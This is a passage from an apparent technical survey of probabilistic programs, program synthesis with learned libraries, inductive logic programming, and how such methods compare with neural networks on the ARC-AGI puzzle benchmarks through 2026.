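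Consider a coin that landed heads 14 times in 20 flips. The following program describes someone who is fairly sure that the coin is normal:

```
fair  = true with probability 0.9
bias  = 0.5 if fair, otherwise any number from 0 to 1
heads = number of heads in 20 flips with that bias
condition on heads = 14
```

The probability of 14 heads in 20 flips is 3.7% if the coin is fair, and 1/21, or 4.8%, if every bias is equally likely. These are the marginal likelihoods of the two cases, meaning the probability of the data after averaging over everything unknown. Multiplying them by the prior weights, 0.9 for a fair coin and 0.1 for an unknown bias, and rescaling gives an 87% probability that the coin is fair and a 52% probability that the next flip is heads. If the modeller can see that the coin is bent and changes a single number in the program's first line, the 0.9, to 0.1, the probability of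 heads rises to 67%.

Most programs have no such simple formula, so computers rely on Monte Carlo methods, which draw random samples. The crudest method is to run the program many times and keep the runs that match the data. Of 100,000 runs of the coin program, about 3,800 would produce 14 heads, and in about 3,300 of those the coin would be fair. But if the data included the order of the flips, only one run in a million would match.

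Better methods avoid this waste. Importance sampling draws the choices from another distribution, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference with weights. If the sampler makes the coin fair in half the runs instead of 90% of them, each fair run counts 1.8 times and each of the others 0.2 times. The proposal can come from a neural network trained to guess likely explanations. As with the policy in Levin tree search, a poor network slows the calculation without changing the answer it converges to, though the estimate may be badly wrong if the sampler stops too soon. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one complete set of choices and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always accepts a change that makes the set more probable and accepts other changes only some of the time, so that in the long run it visits each explanation in proportion to its probability.

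### One-shot learning of handwritten characters

The best-known success of probabilistic programs is Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2015. They released it with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In the main test, the learner sees one image of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character in a set of 20 from the same alphabet that someone else drew.

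Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) represents a handwritten character as a program that draws it stroke by stroke, with random variation. Given an image, it searches for programs that could have produced it. It has already learned from other alphabets which strokes are common and how people combine them. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that the same program can recognise a character and, when run again, generate new examples of it. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports that judges who tried to tell BPL's new examples from human ones were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of the 48 did reliably better than chance.

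In 2015 BPL had a lower error rate than people. The 4.5% error rate measured for people was probably an overestimate, because they answered quickly and had no incentive to do well. A simple neural network made four times as many errors as BPL, but networks have since outperformed BPL. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, trained a network to compare two images part by part. The table gives error rates after training on 30 alphabets and on only five.

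| Learner | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21.0% |
| The same, with rotated copies as extra training characters | 1.75% | 4.9% |
| The same, with rotated copies and joint matching | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Joint matching uses the fact that the 20 test images all show different characters. Without the rotated copies, it reduced the network's error to zero after training on 30 alphabets, but only to 18.6% after five. BPL's remaining advantage was that it could learn from little data, and that disappeared once the network had both artificial training examples and joint matching. BPL also benefited from training on recordings of pen movements and from a built-in assumption that characters consist of strokes, neither of which the networks had.

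### Programs that write the model

BPL's designers wrote the general model of drawing themselves. Other work automates more of this step by inferring the model from data. Saad, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2019), in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, put a prior on programs in small languages designed for time series or tables, and used Bayesian inference to find programs that fit the data.

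*Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) made this faster for time series. Each candidate is a formula that combines simple patterns, such as a trend and a seasonal cycle. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of candidates. *gallifrey* (2025), which applies the method to astronomical measurements, explains how the population starts as a sample from the prior and gradually comes to represent the posterior. As more data come in, candidates that predicted them well gain weight, while random changes to the formulas keep the population varied. Saad and colleagues report that their method ran 10 to 100 times faster than earlier searches over the same models. On 1,428 economic data sets, it forecast more accurately than widely used statistical and neural methods of the time.

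Language models have removed the need for a special-purpose language. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) gives a language model a description of a problem in plain English and has it write about a thousand probabilistic programs. A sampler does the inference in each program that runs. The final answer is an average in which program m has the weight

p(m | t) · p(x | m),

the probability that the language model writes m given the text t, times the marginal likelihood of the data x. The language model therefore supplies the prior, and nobody has to write it down, which also means that nobody can inspect it directly.

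One test used 22 days of weather. It had rained on 8 of them, including the last three, and the weather had switched between wet and dry only four times. Many of the programs treated the days as independent and put the chance of rain the next day near 36%, while others used the previous day's weather and put it near 67%. Weighting by marginal likelihood favoured a program that tracked several days, and the final estimate was 79%. Most of the code failed on harder problems. In a task about the density of gold along a rod, only 71 of 16,384 programs worked with the larger data set. Domke used Llama-3.3-70B, which is well behind current models at writing code. In two other tests, the weighted average was not clearly better than a plain average of all the working programs.

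Later systems search for models instead of drawing them all at once. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo with a language model that proposes and revises candidates. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a language model also writes the programs, and sequential Monte Carlo calculates their marginal likelihoods.

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a small program for each new situation. They tested this system on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, some with details added by volunteers, and asked who was strong and who would win. The system's answers were closer to people's than those of the same language model working alone. This is evidence about how people reason, but it does not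 show that the system's answers were more accurate.

### CASSANDRA

To plan, an agent needs a model of how its actions change the world. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) divides this model into two parts. For predictable effects, such as the price of a new oven, a language model writes ordinary code and corrects it against recorded data. For uncertain effects, such as the number of customers, the system uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which others. It searches for a diagram that fits the data, has few arrows and gets a high plausibility score from the language model. This score is the probability that the language model answers "yes" when asked whether the diagram agrees with a written description of the environment.

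In a simulated coffee shop, an agent that planned with CASSANDRA had an average budget of 9,951 after 50 days. The average was 4,853 when the model treated the variables as independent and 988 when it used a random chain of dependencies. The four versions that Lymperopoulos and colleagues compared predicted the next day about equally accurately, so measuring prediction error would not have revealed which were bad for planning. A person could, however, inspect the arrows in CASSANDRA's diagram. They correctly showed that satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, which the description had not mentioned, but wrongly linked the stocks of coffee and milk.

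In a harder theme-park simulation, agents using CASSANDRA avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in about 95% of runs, compared with 27% for a system in which a language model predicted each next state. But the search took about an hour per action. People had to specify which variables were predictable, and the diagram covered only six of the uncertain ones. The strength of each dependency came from a small neural network, so only the diagram is readable.

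### Where the approach breaks down

Bayesian inference is intractable for probabilistic programs in general, and the standard algorithms can fail without any visible error. One common cause is a posterior with several separate peaks, each a different explanation of the data. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves in small steps, so it may never cross between two peaks if every route passes through a point a million times less probable than either. The samples then make one explanation look nearly certain and omit the other. A population of candidates can cover several peaks, but only if some candidates start near each one.

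Even a distribution with a single peak can be hard to approximate. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, examines a standard model of the effects of coaching in eight schools, in which the effects vary around a common average. A program can draw each school's effect directly, or draw a standard random number, scale it and add the average. Both programs define the same model. But in the direct version, when the schools differ little, all eight effects must lie close to the average, so the region of plausible values narrows like a funnel. Domke's method estimates marginal likelihoods with a bell-shaped approximation, which fits a funnel badly. It gave the scaled version 1.9 times the weight of the direct one, and 8.9 times in a similar model with 64 groups. A cruder approximation gave a ratio of up to 31.9, and for some statistical models it favoured the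 direct version instead. In 360 programs written by six language models, some language models always used the direct version and others never did, so a language model's coding habits can change which hypothesis gets the most weight. Xu proposes generating equivalent versions, checking numerically that they match, and using the best estimate among them.

More computation does not help if all the models are wrong. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, had a language model write 250 programs to predict losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires in American counties. Bayesian averaging gave at least 99.8% of the weight to a single program in each case, although there was no reason to think any of them was correct. As data accumulate, Bayesian averaging gives more and more weight to the least bad model, so the weights look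 like near-certainty. Bhide and colleagues instead chose weights according to how well the programs predicted data points left out of the fit. This spread the weight over two or three programs and predicted about as well. A safety scheme that relied on accurate estimates of the learner's uncertainty would need something like this, though even the new weights cannot account for possibilities that none of the programs contains.

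Raw perception remains a weakness. The successful systems in this section took short bit strings, tables of named variables, or line drawings as input. Arriaga and colleagues note in *Bayesian Inverse Graphics for Few-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) that BPL's character model does not carry over directly to three-dimensional objects under realistic lighting. A program for photographs would have to describe shapes, surfaces, lights and the camera, and the sampler would have to recover them all from the pixels.

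The last difficulty is supplying the models. Wong and colleagues note that hand-built Bayesian models have matched human judgments in many areas, but that each works only within the scope its designer gave it. A language model can write a new Bayesian model for almost any situation, but the result depends on the language model's knowledge. Lymperopoulos and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of CASSANDRA, along with its need for a good written description of the environment.

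## Program synthesis with a learned library

Search time depends on the language the learner writes programs in, because an idea that takes thirty symbols in one language may take five in another. Program synthesis from examples therefore usually starts with a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose commands suit one kind of task. Designing a good DSL takes a lot of work, so since about 2010 researchers have been building systems that extend the language automatically.

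### Synthesis from examples

Suppose a user wants a program that turns "Alan Turing" into "A.T." and "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". The basic commands of the DSL, called primitives, might include splitting a text at a space, taking the first letter of a text and joining two texts. The synthesiser combines primitives into programs, runs each program on the example inputs, and returns the first one that gives the right output for every example. Microsoft Excel includes a tool of this kind.

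Many programs will pass the test, so the synthesiser tries candidates in order of their prior probability. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, give each primitive f a probability and multiply these to get the prior of a program:

P(program) = P(f₁) × P(f₂) × … × P(fₙ).

If all primitives are equally likely, this order simply puts shorter programs first.

With 50 primitives, there are 50^10, or about 10^17, possible programs ten symbols long. A computer that tests a million per second would need 3,100 years to try them all. Types rule out many of these programs. For example, if a primitive measures the length of a list, the search can skip programs that apply it to a number. If only 10 of the 50 primitives fit at each position, 10^10 programs remain, and the same computer can test them all in under three hours.

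The search can also keep just one of several programs that behave alike, such as x + 1 and 1 + x, an example from *AbstractBeam* (2024). A synthesiser that builds large programs out of small ones can run every fragment on the example inputs and keep only the shortest fragment for each set of outputs. Discarding the others never prevents it from finding a program that passes the examples, but they may behave differently from the kept fragment on other inputs.

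A better language can help even more. Suppose someone adds a primitive that does the job of four symbols in the ten-symbol solution. The solution now has seven symbols, and there are 51^7, or about 10^12, programs of that length. Without pruning, the search takes ten days instead of 3,100 years. But a primitive the task does not need makes the search longer. One such primitive adds 22% to the number of ten-symbol programs, and twenty multiply it by 29.

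### DreamCoder's cycle

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is a system that adds primitives to its own language. It repeats a cycle of three phases on a set of training tasks, typically 100 to 200.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder tries to solve tasks. A neural network called the recognition network uses a task's examples to estimate how likely each function in the library is to appear in the solution. DreamCoder then tries programs in order of estimated probability and keeps up to five that solve the task.

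In the abstraction phase, it looks for pieces that several solutions share and turns them into new library functions. It chooses them by minimum description length, so it minimises

length of the library + total length of all solutions, rewritten with that library.

Suppose a four-symbol piece occurs in six solutions, taking up 24 symbols. Defining it in the library takes four symbols and each use takes one, so the total falls to ten. A piece that occurs only once would take five symbols instead of four, so it stays out of the library.

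Shared pieces can be hard to spot because each solution may express them differently. In one example, one program doubled every number in a list and another subtracted one from every number, each with its own loop. DreamCoder considers all the equivalent programs it can reach in a few rewriting steps, about 10^14 in this case. It can do this in minutes because it stores only one copy of each part that these versions share. Here it found "map", a standard function that applies any given operation to every item in a list.

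In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains the recognition network. Half of the training data comes from real tasks that DreamCoder has already solved. A few hundred real tasks don't provide enough data, so the other half comes from imagined tasks. To create one, DreamCoder assembles a random program from its library and runs it to produce a task. It then searches for the most probable program that solves the task, and the network learns to predict that program. As the library improves, the imagined tasks become more varied and more useful for training.

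Ellis and colleagues estimate that the difficulty of the search grows roughly as b^d, where d is the length of the program and b is the number of plausible choices at each step. The library speeds up the search by reducing d, and the network does so by reducing b. For a ten-symbol program, a network that narrows 50 choices to 5 cuts the number of candidates from about 10^17 to 10^7.

### What DreamCoder learned

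Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains. The table gives results for five of them.

| Domain | Training tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 128 | Solved 79.6% of 108 competition problems, compared with 3.7% before training |
| Line drawings | 80 | Solved nearly all of 80 new drawings |
| Block towers | About 54 | Solved nearly all of about 54 new towers |
| Physics formulas | 60 | Found 93% of these 60 formulas from numerical data |
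| Basic list programming | 20 | Solved all 20 |

The last two rows give success on the training tasks, so they are weak evidence of generalisation. The text-editing result is more informative. With an hour and eight processors for each problem, DreamCoder solved 84.3% of the problems from the 2017 competition, where the best competitor had solved 82.4% with the same resources. DreamCoder used a single learned library, although the competition provided a separate hand-made set of primitives for every problem. On new drawing and tower tasks, no other method that Ellis and colleagues tried solved more than 60%, including versions of DreamCoder without the network or the library.

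In list processing, DreamCoder built up to sorting in stages. It learned to filter a list, then to find the largest number, and then to find the nth largest. Its sorting program lists the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The program makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. Written in the original primitives, it has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would have needed more than 10^72 years to find it.

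Training typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The basic list programming in the last row of the table took longer because DreamCoder started with little more than recursion and a few commands from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It rediscovered much of the standard toolkit for working with lists, but needed five days on 64 processors, about a year of processor time, to solve 20 introductory-level exercises.

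### Stitch and LILO

DreamCoder's abstraction phase could not handle large collections of programs, because the number of ways to rewrite them grows exponentially. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced a tool called Stitch that constructs the shared function directly. In their example, three programs contain these expressions:

```
3 + (2 + 4) × 2
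3 + 4 × (3 + x)
2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))
```

The best function to add is f(a, b) = 3 + a × b. Stitch finds it by starting with a blank and filling it in step by step, first to "3 + ?" and then to "3 + ? × ?". A step can reduce the number of places where the pattern fits, but never increase it. The total size of the expressions that fit the pattern is therefore an upper limit on how much any completed version could save. If that limit is lower than the saving from the best function found so far, Stitch abandons the pattern and all its possible completions.

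Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and found libraries that compressed the programs about as well or better. It compares only how programs are written, so it can treat x + 1 and 1 + x as different. Bowers and colleagues show that Stitch can be combined with DreamCoder's rewriting.

Grand and colleagues' LILO system uses Stitch for compression and adds a language model. The model reads an English description of the task and writes candidate programs, and then an enumerative search like DreamCoder's follows. The model also names each new library function and writes a short explanation of it. The table shows the average share of test tasks solved over three runs. The table's version of DreamCoder also used Stitch and the English descriptions.

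| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 44% | 95% | 29% |
| Language model only | 76% | 89% | 32% |
| Language model and enumeration | 77% | 96% | 38% |
| Language model and unnamed library | 53% | 86% | 21% |
| Language model and named library | 63% | 88% | 21% |
| LILO (all parts) | 77% | 97% | 49% |

LILO did best, but the library contributed little in the first two domains. It added 11 points for drawings, where the standard deviation between LILO's runs was 22 points. Without enumeration, a search that tries programs one by one, the library made the language model perform worse, and naming the library's functions only partly reversed the loss. The library helped more clearly when Grand and colleagues removed the language model after training and relied on enumeration. Enumeration solved 22%, 29% and 1% of the tasks in the three domains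 with the starting language, and 64%, 93% and 41% with LILO's library. The learned library thus helped enumeration much more than it helped a language model that could already write programs.

### Libraries written by language models

Other systems have a language model build a library as it works. LEGO-Prover, for example, turns proofs written in English into proofs that a computer can check, and stores lemmas for later use. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) found that LEGO-Prover and a similar system, TroVE, hardly ever reused what they stored. It attributed most of the systems' improvement to the model correcting its own errors and comparing several answers.

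The same researchers examined LEGO-Prover more closely in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025). Among 189 successful proofs by GPT-4o mini, no stored lemma appeared word for word in more than one. Each LEGO-Prover attempt also cost about six times as much as one by a simpler method without a library. For the same money, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% of the problems and the simpler method solved 35.9%. With GPT-4o and o3-mini, the two methods performed about equally well.

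*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee et al., 2025) extends library learning from small specialised languages to Python. Its method, Librarian, uses a language model to rewrite a few related programs in eight ways with shared functions. It rejects any version that passes fewer tests than the original and keeps the one with the shortest description length. On solutions to programming contests, this reduced the description length by 47% and raised the share of tests passed by six percentage points to 91%. But 38% of the library functions were used only once. Coding agents from early 2025 did worse on whole software projects. Their attempts to create a shared library increased the description length in all 12 groups of projects for which the paper lists results.

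Agents have since become much better at this. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 15 libraries from specifications that left the design open, and three weaker models then used them to solve 242 programming problems. A program scores well if it passes its tests and is nearly as simple as an expert's. The models scored 48.9 with libraries by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, compared with 46.6 with established libraries written by people and 34.4 with no library. They passed about 86% of the tests with or without a library, so the libraries made their code simpler but not more correct.

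For 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents reproduced the main concepts of the existing human-written library. This falls short of DreamCoder's aim of discovering concepts from solved tasks. The models that used the libraries often rewrote code the libraries already provided. Orlanski and colleagues attribute 64% of the unnecessary code they sampled to rigid or long-winded interfaces, and only 14% to missing features.

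Reuse has worked better where an explicit planner depends on the library. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes abstract actions for simple video games and specifies when each is possible and what it changes. In a labyrinth game, the system, TheoryCoder-2, learned an action for moving onto an object, which it then reused in a maze and in Sokoban. People had to write such actions by hand for its predecessor. They still give TheoryCoder-2 a few unrelated examples, which help the model choose a suitable level of detail.

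### Learning rules in logic

Inductive logic programming applies the same idea to logical rules. The learner receives background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. It searches for a set of rules H that, together with B, implies as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

*Inductive logic programming at 30* illustrates this with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. The background knowledge is that Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, that Claire and Dave are estate agents, and that Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. One kind of learner starts with a rule that is too general and adds conditions:

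1. "Everyone is happy" wrongly includes Bob, Claire and Dave.
2. "Lego builders are happy" excludes Claire and Dave but still includes Bob.
3. "Lego builders who enjoy Lego are happy" fits all four people.

Some other learners start with a very specific rule and remove conditions, while others translate the problem into constraints for a general-purpose solver. In every case, someone must limit the possible rules, for instance by setting a maximum number of variables, because there would otherwise be infinitely many.

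Because rules can refer to themselves, a learner can use a few examples to find a program that works on inputs of any size. For example, a learner given three words and their last letters can find that the last item of a list is its first item if nothing follows it, and otherwise the last item of the rest. Some learners also invent concepts. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) gives the example of learning which numbers are even from only zero and the relation "comes next after". The solution introduces a new relation, "comes two after", which plays the same role as a library function in DreamCoder.

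Scientists have used inductive logic programming to relate the structure of drugs to their activity. The Robot Scientist, a laboratory system, used it to form hypotheses about yeast genes, then designed and ran experiments to test them. *XAI-LAW* (2026) applies the method to legal decisions.

### Noise, measurements and missing concepts

Synthesis from examples usually requires a program to match every example exactly. If one of 15 examples contains a typo, the correct program fails, and the search either finds nothing or returns a program with an exception for the typo. A probabilistic program can allow for some irregularity. DreamCoder, for instance, used a list of prices to learn a pattern that generates other plausible prices. Even so, Ellis and colleagues list widespread noise as a main challenge for the field.

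Continuous quantities are difficult because nobody can enumerate all the real numbers. When DreamCoder fitted curves, it searched for the equation's form and set the constants by gradient descent, with a penalty for each extra constant. For images, it relied on a neural network to suggest programs. Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues wrote in *Neurosymbolic Programming* (2021) that traditional symbolic methods could not handle sensory input. TheoryCoder, the predecessor of TheoryCoder-2, worked only when its input was already a list of objects with coordinates.

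The results also depend heavily on the primitives people provide. *Inductive logic programming at 30* describes how a learner could discover quicksort, a sorting method, from a few examples. But the learner is given a command that splits a list into smaller and larger numbers, which is the central idea of quicksort. Ellis and colleagues doubt that starting from almost nothing is the best route to AI and recommend building in more knowledge.

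A learned library can reduce this dependence, but compression is an imperfect guide to what belongs in it. Adding any fragment that occurs often enough will shorten the existing solutions, even if a programmer wouldn't recognise it as a concept. Stitch gives its functions labels such as "fn_43", and someone must work out that fn_43 replaces one piece of text with another. Future tasks may also need different functions from past ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies this problem in people, using tasks whose mix changes over time.

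### The parts that are already neural

Most of these systems are hybrids. The table shows what does each job.

| System | Proposes programs | Chooses library functions | Checks programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | Enumeration, guided by a network | Compression | Running the examples |
| LILO | Language model, then guided enumeration | Compression; a language model names them | Running the examples |
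| Librarian | Language model | Language model proposes; description length decides | Running the tests |
| TheoryCoder-2 | Language model | Language model | Planning and playing the game |

As in Levin tree search, DreamCoder's network only guides the search. But this guidance influences what ends up in the library, because DreamCoder can only compress solutions it has found. Ellis and colleagues report that DreamCoder learned libraries with more layers when it used the network.

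Librarian relies more heavily on neural networks. It measures a program's length by how improbable the code is under a language model, so familiar-looking code counts as short. This avoids the cryptic programs that people write when they compete to use the fewest characters. In a small blind test, the measure also matched the researchers' own preferences better than a symbol count did. But the prior is hidden in a language model's weights, as it is in Domke's method.

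## How program induction scores against neural networks

The systems described so far worked on different problems, from sorting lists to recognising handwriting, so their results do not give an overall comparison with deep learning. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, comes closest. Developers have entered both kinds of system in its contests, and the puzzles suit program induction unusually well.

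### The puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and its 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2, use small coloured grids. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden rule has changed them. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. In this invented example, B is blue, R is red and a dot is an empty cell:

```
Pair 1    . . . . .        . . . . .
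          B B . . B   →    R R . . .
          B . . . .        R . . . .
```

Pair 2    B . . . .        . . . . .
          . . B B .   →    . . R R .
          . . B B .        . . R R .

Test      . . B B .
          . . B . .   →    ?
          B . . . .
```

At least two rules fit both pairs. Most people would probably choose to keep the largest shape, paint it red and erase the rest, which leaves a red three-cell shape at the top of the last grid. Another rule is to keep the lowest shape and paint it red, which leaves a single red cell in the corner. A third pair could rule out one of them. Without it, the answer depends on the solver's inductive bias.

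*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) explains why the format is hard for both approaches. No two tasks share a rule, so nobody can write the rules into a solver in advance, and two to six examples are too few to train a network in the usual way. To keep the tasks fair, the rules use only notions that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. The median attempt by a person takes 2.3 minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, concludes from a study with human volunteers that people with no training can solve every ARC-AGI-2 task.

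Still, the tasks avoid most of the known weaknesses of program induction. The grids are arrays of symbols with no noise or continuous quantities, and a solver can test any candidate program by running it on the examples.

Search still takes a lot of computation, however, when a task combines several rules. If a language has 100 grid operations and the rule above takes four of them, a computer that tests a million programs per second can try every candidate in under two minutes. If a task combines three such rules, the same search would take 32 billion years. According to Case and Danger, ARC-AGI-2's designers removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve, and most of the new tasks combine two or more rules.

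*Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for newcomers, lists about 1,000 public training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, 120 public evaluation tasks, and 120 unpublished "semi-private" tasks that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses to test commercial models. Contest entries run offline and are ranked on another 120 private tasks. Scores on public tasks are less trustworthy because developers can study the tasks and the answers may be in a model's training data.

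### Contest results from 2020 to 2026

In the first contest, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. By 2023 the best score was 30%, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize (2024) reports that it rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. By then, the leading teams had turned to test-time training, in which a neural network briefly adjusts its weights using the examples from the puzzle it is solving.

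Scores fell back down on ARC-AGI-2. Of the 1,455 teams that entered in 2025, the winner solved 24% of the private tasks at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. The winning system, NVARC, was a small language model by current standards, with 4 billion parameters, and NVIDIA researchers had fine-tuned it on puzzles of this kind. It used test-time training rather than program search.

People who relied on explicit programs found the new tasks very difficult. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work using language models to write Python solutions, which ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private tasks. Berman had done well on ARC-AGI-1 by evolving Python functions, but reports in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that many ARC-AGI-2 rules became unwieldy and brittle when written as code. He switched to evolving English instructions,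 which a language model then carried out. People can read these instructions, but a proof tool can't work with them because they have no exact meaning.

The ARC Prize 2026 results came out on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Four teams passed the 85% target that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) had set for systems running within its computing limits. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives the winning score and confirms that it came from hidden tasks.

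Neither news report describes how Chen's system works. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which suggests that the leading entries mixed the two approaches, but the phrase is too vague to credit the win to either. A clearer result comes from a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch with no general language training. It scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses hidden tasks despite its name. That is well above the 2025 winner's score.

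### Interactive games

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with simple games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes the format. At each step, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. The score compares the number of actions used on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A system gets 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

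This format should also suit program induction, because a short program could state the rules of each game and predict the result of any action. But the high scores came from large neural networks. When the benchmark appeared, the best leading commercial model scored 0.51% on the semi-private games. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, and results later in the year were far higher.

Scores depended heavily on the test conditions. In ARC Prize's standard condition, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard condition had greatly understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The table gives the later scores that ARC Prize and Faisal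 report.

| Model | Standard condition | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the semi-private games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The 99.9% run still cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% run about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

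Explicit programs may still be useful for the games despite these results, since GPT-6 Astra kept code-like symbolic notes and, when allowed to, wrote its own solvers. Zeng and colleagues had language models write each game's rules as a program, and report scores of 99% and 95% on the public games, depending on the models. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) describes its entry at the contest's first milestone as a small language model that wrote and ran Python. In all these systems, a trained network wrote the programs.

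### Learning from the puzzles alone

A large language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so we learn little about the two ways of learning by comparing it with a program search that starts from nothing. Small networks trained only on puzzles make a fairer comparison.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has about 7 million parameters; NVARC has more than 500 times as many. The model repeatedly revises a draft answer and a separate set of internal numbers. During training, it learns from the errors in its successive drafts, not just the last one. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that scored almost the same, 44% and 7%, after training for an hour and a half on one graphics card.

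CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, is harder to classify. It assumes that the shortest program that prints a whole puzzle, with the missing answer filled in, probably contains the right answer. Searching through all programs would take far too long, so CompressARC considers only those that contain a particular neural network layout, with the weights and any corrections to the network's output written in as constants. These constants make up most of the program's length. Gradient descent can reduce an estimate of that length, so CompressARC can search for a short program by training the network.

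CompressARC's network starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* stresses that the method uses no other data and, in most senses of the word, no search. It solved about 20% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, 34% of the easier training tasks, and 4% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2. This is good evidence that a preference for short descriptions helps a learner generalise from very little data. But the resulting "program" is mostly a list of network weights, which is no easier to understand than any other network, so an inductive bias toward simplicity doesn't guarantee readable code.

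Systems that do produce readable code have often scored much lower. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* presents a 2026 solver that uses a neural component to suggest programs about objects, written in a small purpose-built language. The solver is efficient and interpretable, but it solved only 13.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and 3.5% of the evaluation tasks.

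### AlexNot

The best recent result for program induction without a neural network comes from AlexNot, which Nicky Case and Nora Danger built to see how far they could get without deep learning. It looks for programs that compress the puzzle, scoring each by combining its errors on the examples with its complexity, much as the minimum description length principle does. Case and Danger add two other preferences for simplicity, drawn from language and perception.

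AlexNot finds these programs by evolutionary search, in which it alters promising candidates, scores the new versions and continues from the better ones. Random changes would waste most of the effort, so AlexNot uses pattern-matchers, explicit routines that look for the kinds of regularity the puzzles rely on and use them to guide the search. DreamCoder's recognition network serves roughly the same purpose. The search produces a set of programs with approximate probabilities, not just a single best answer, and a person can read every step of the reasoning.

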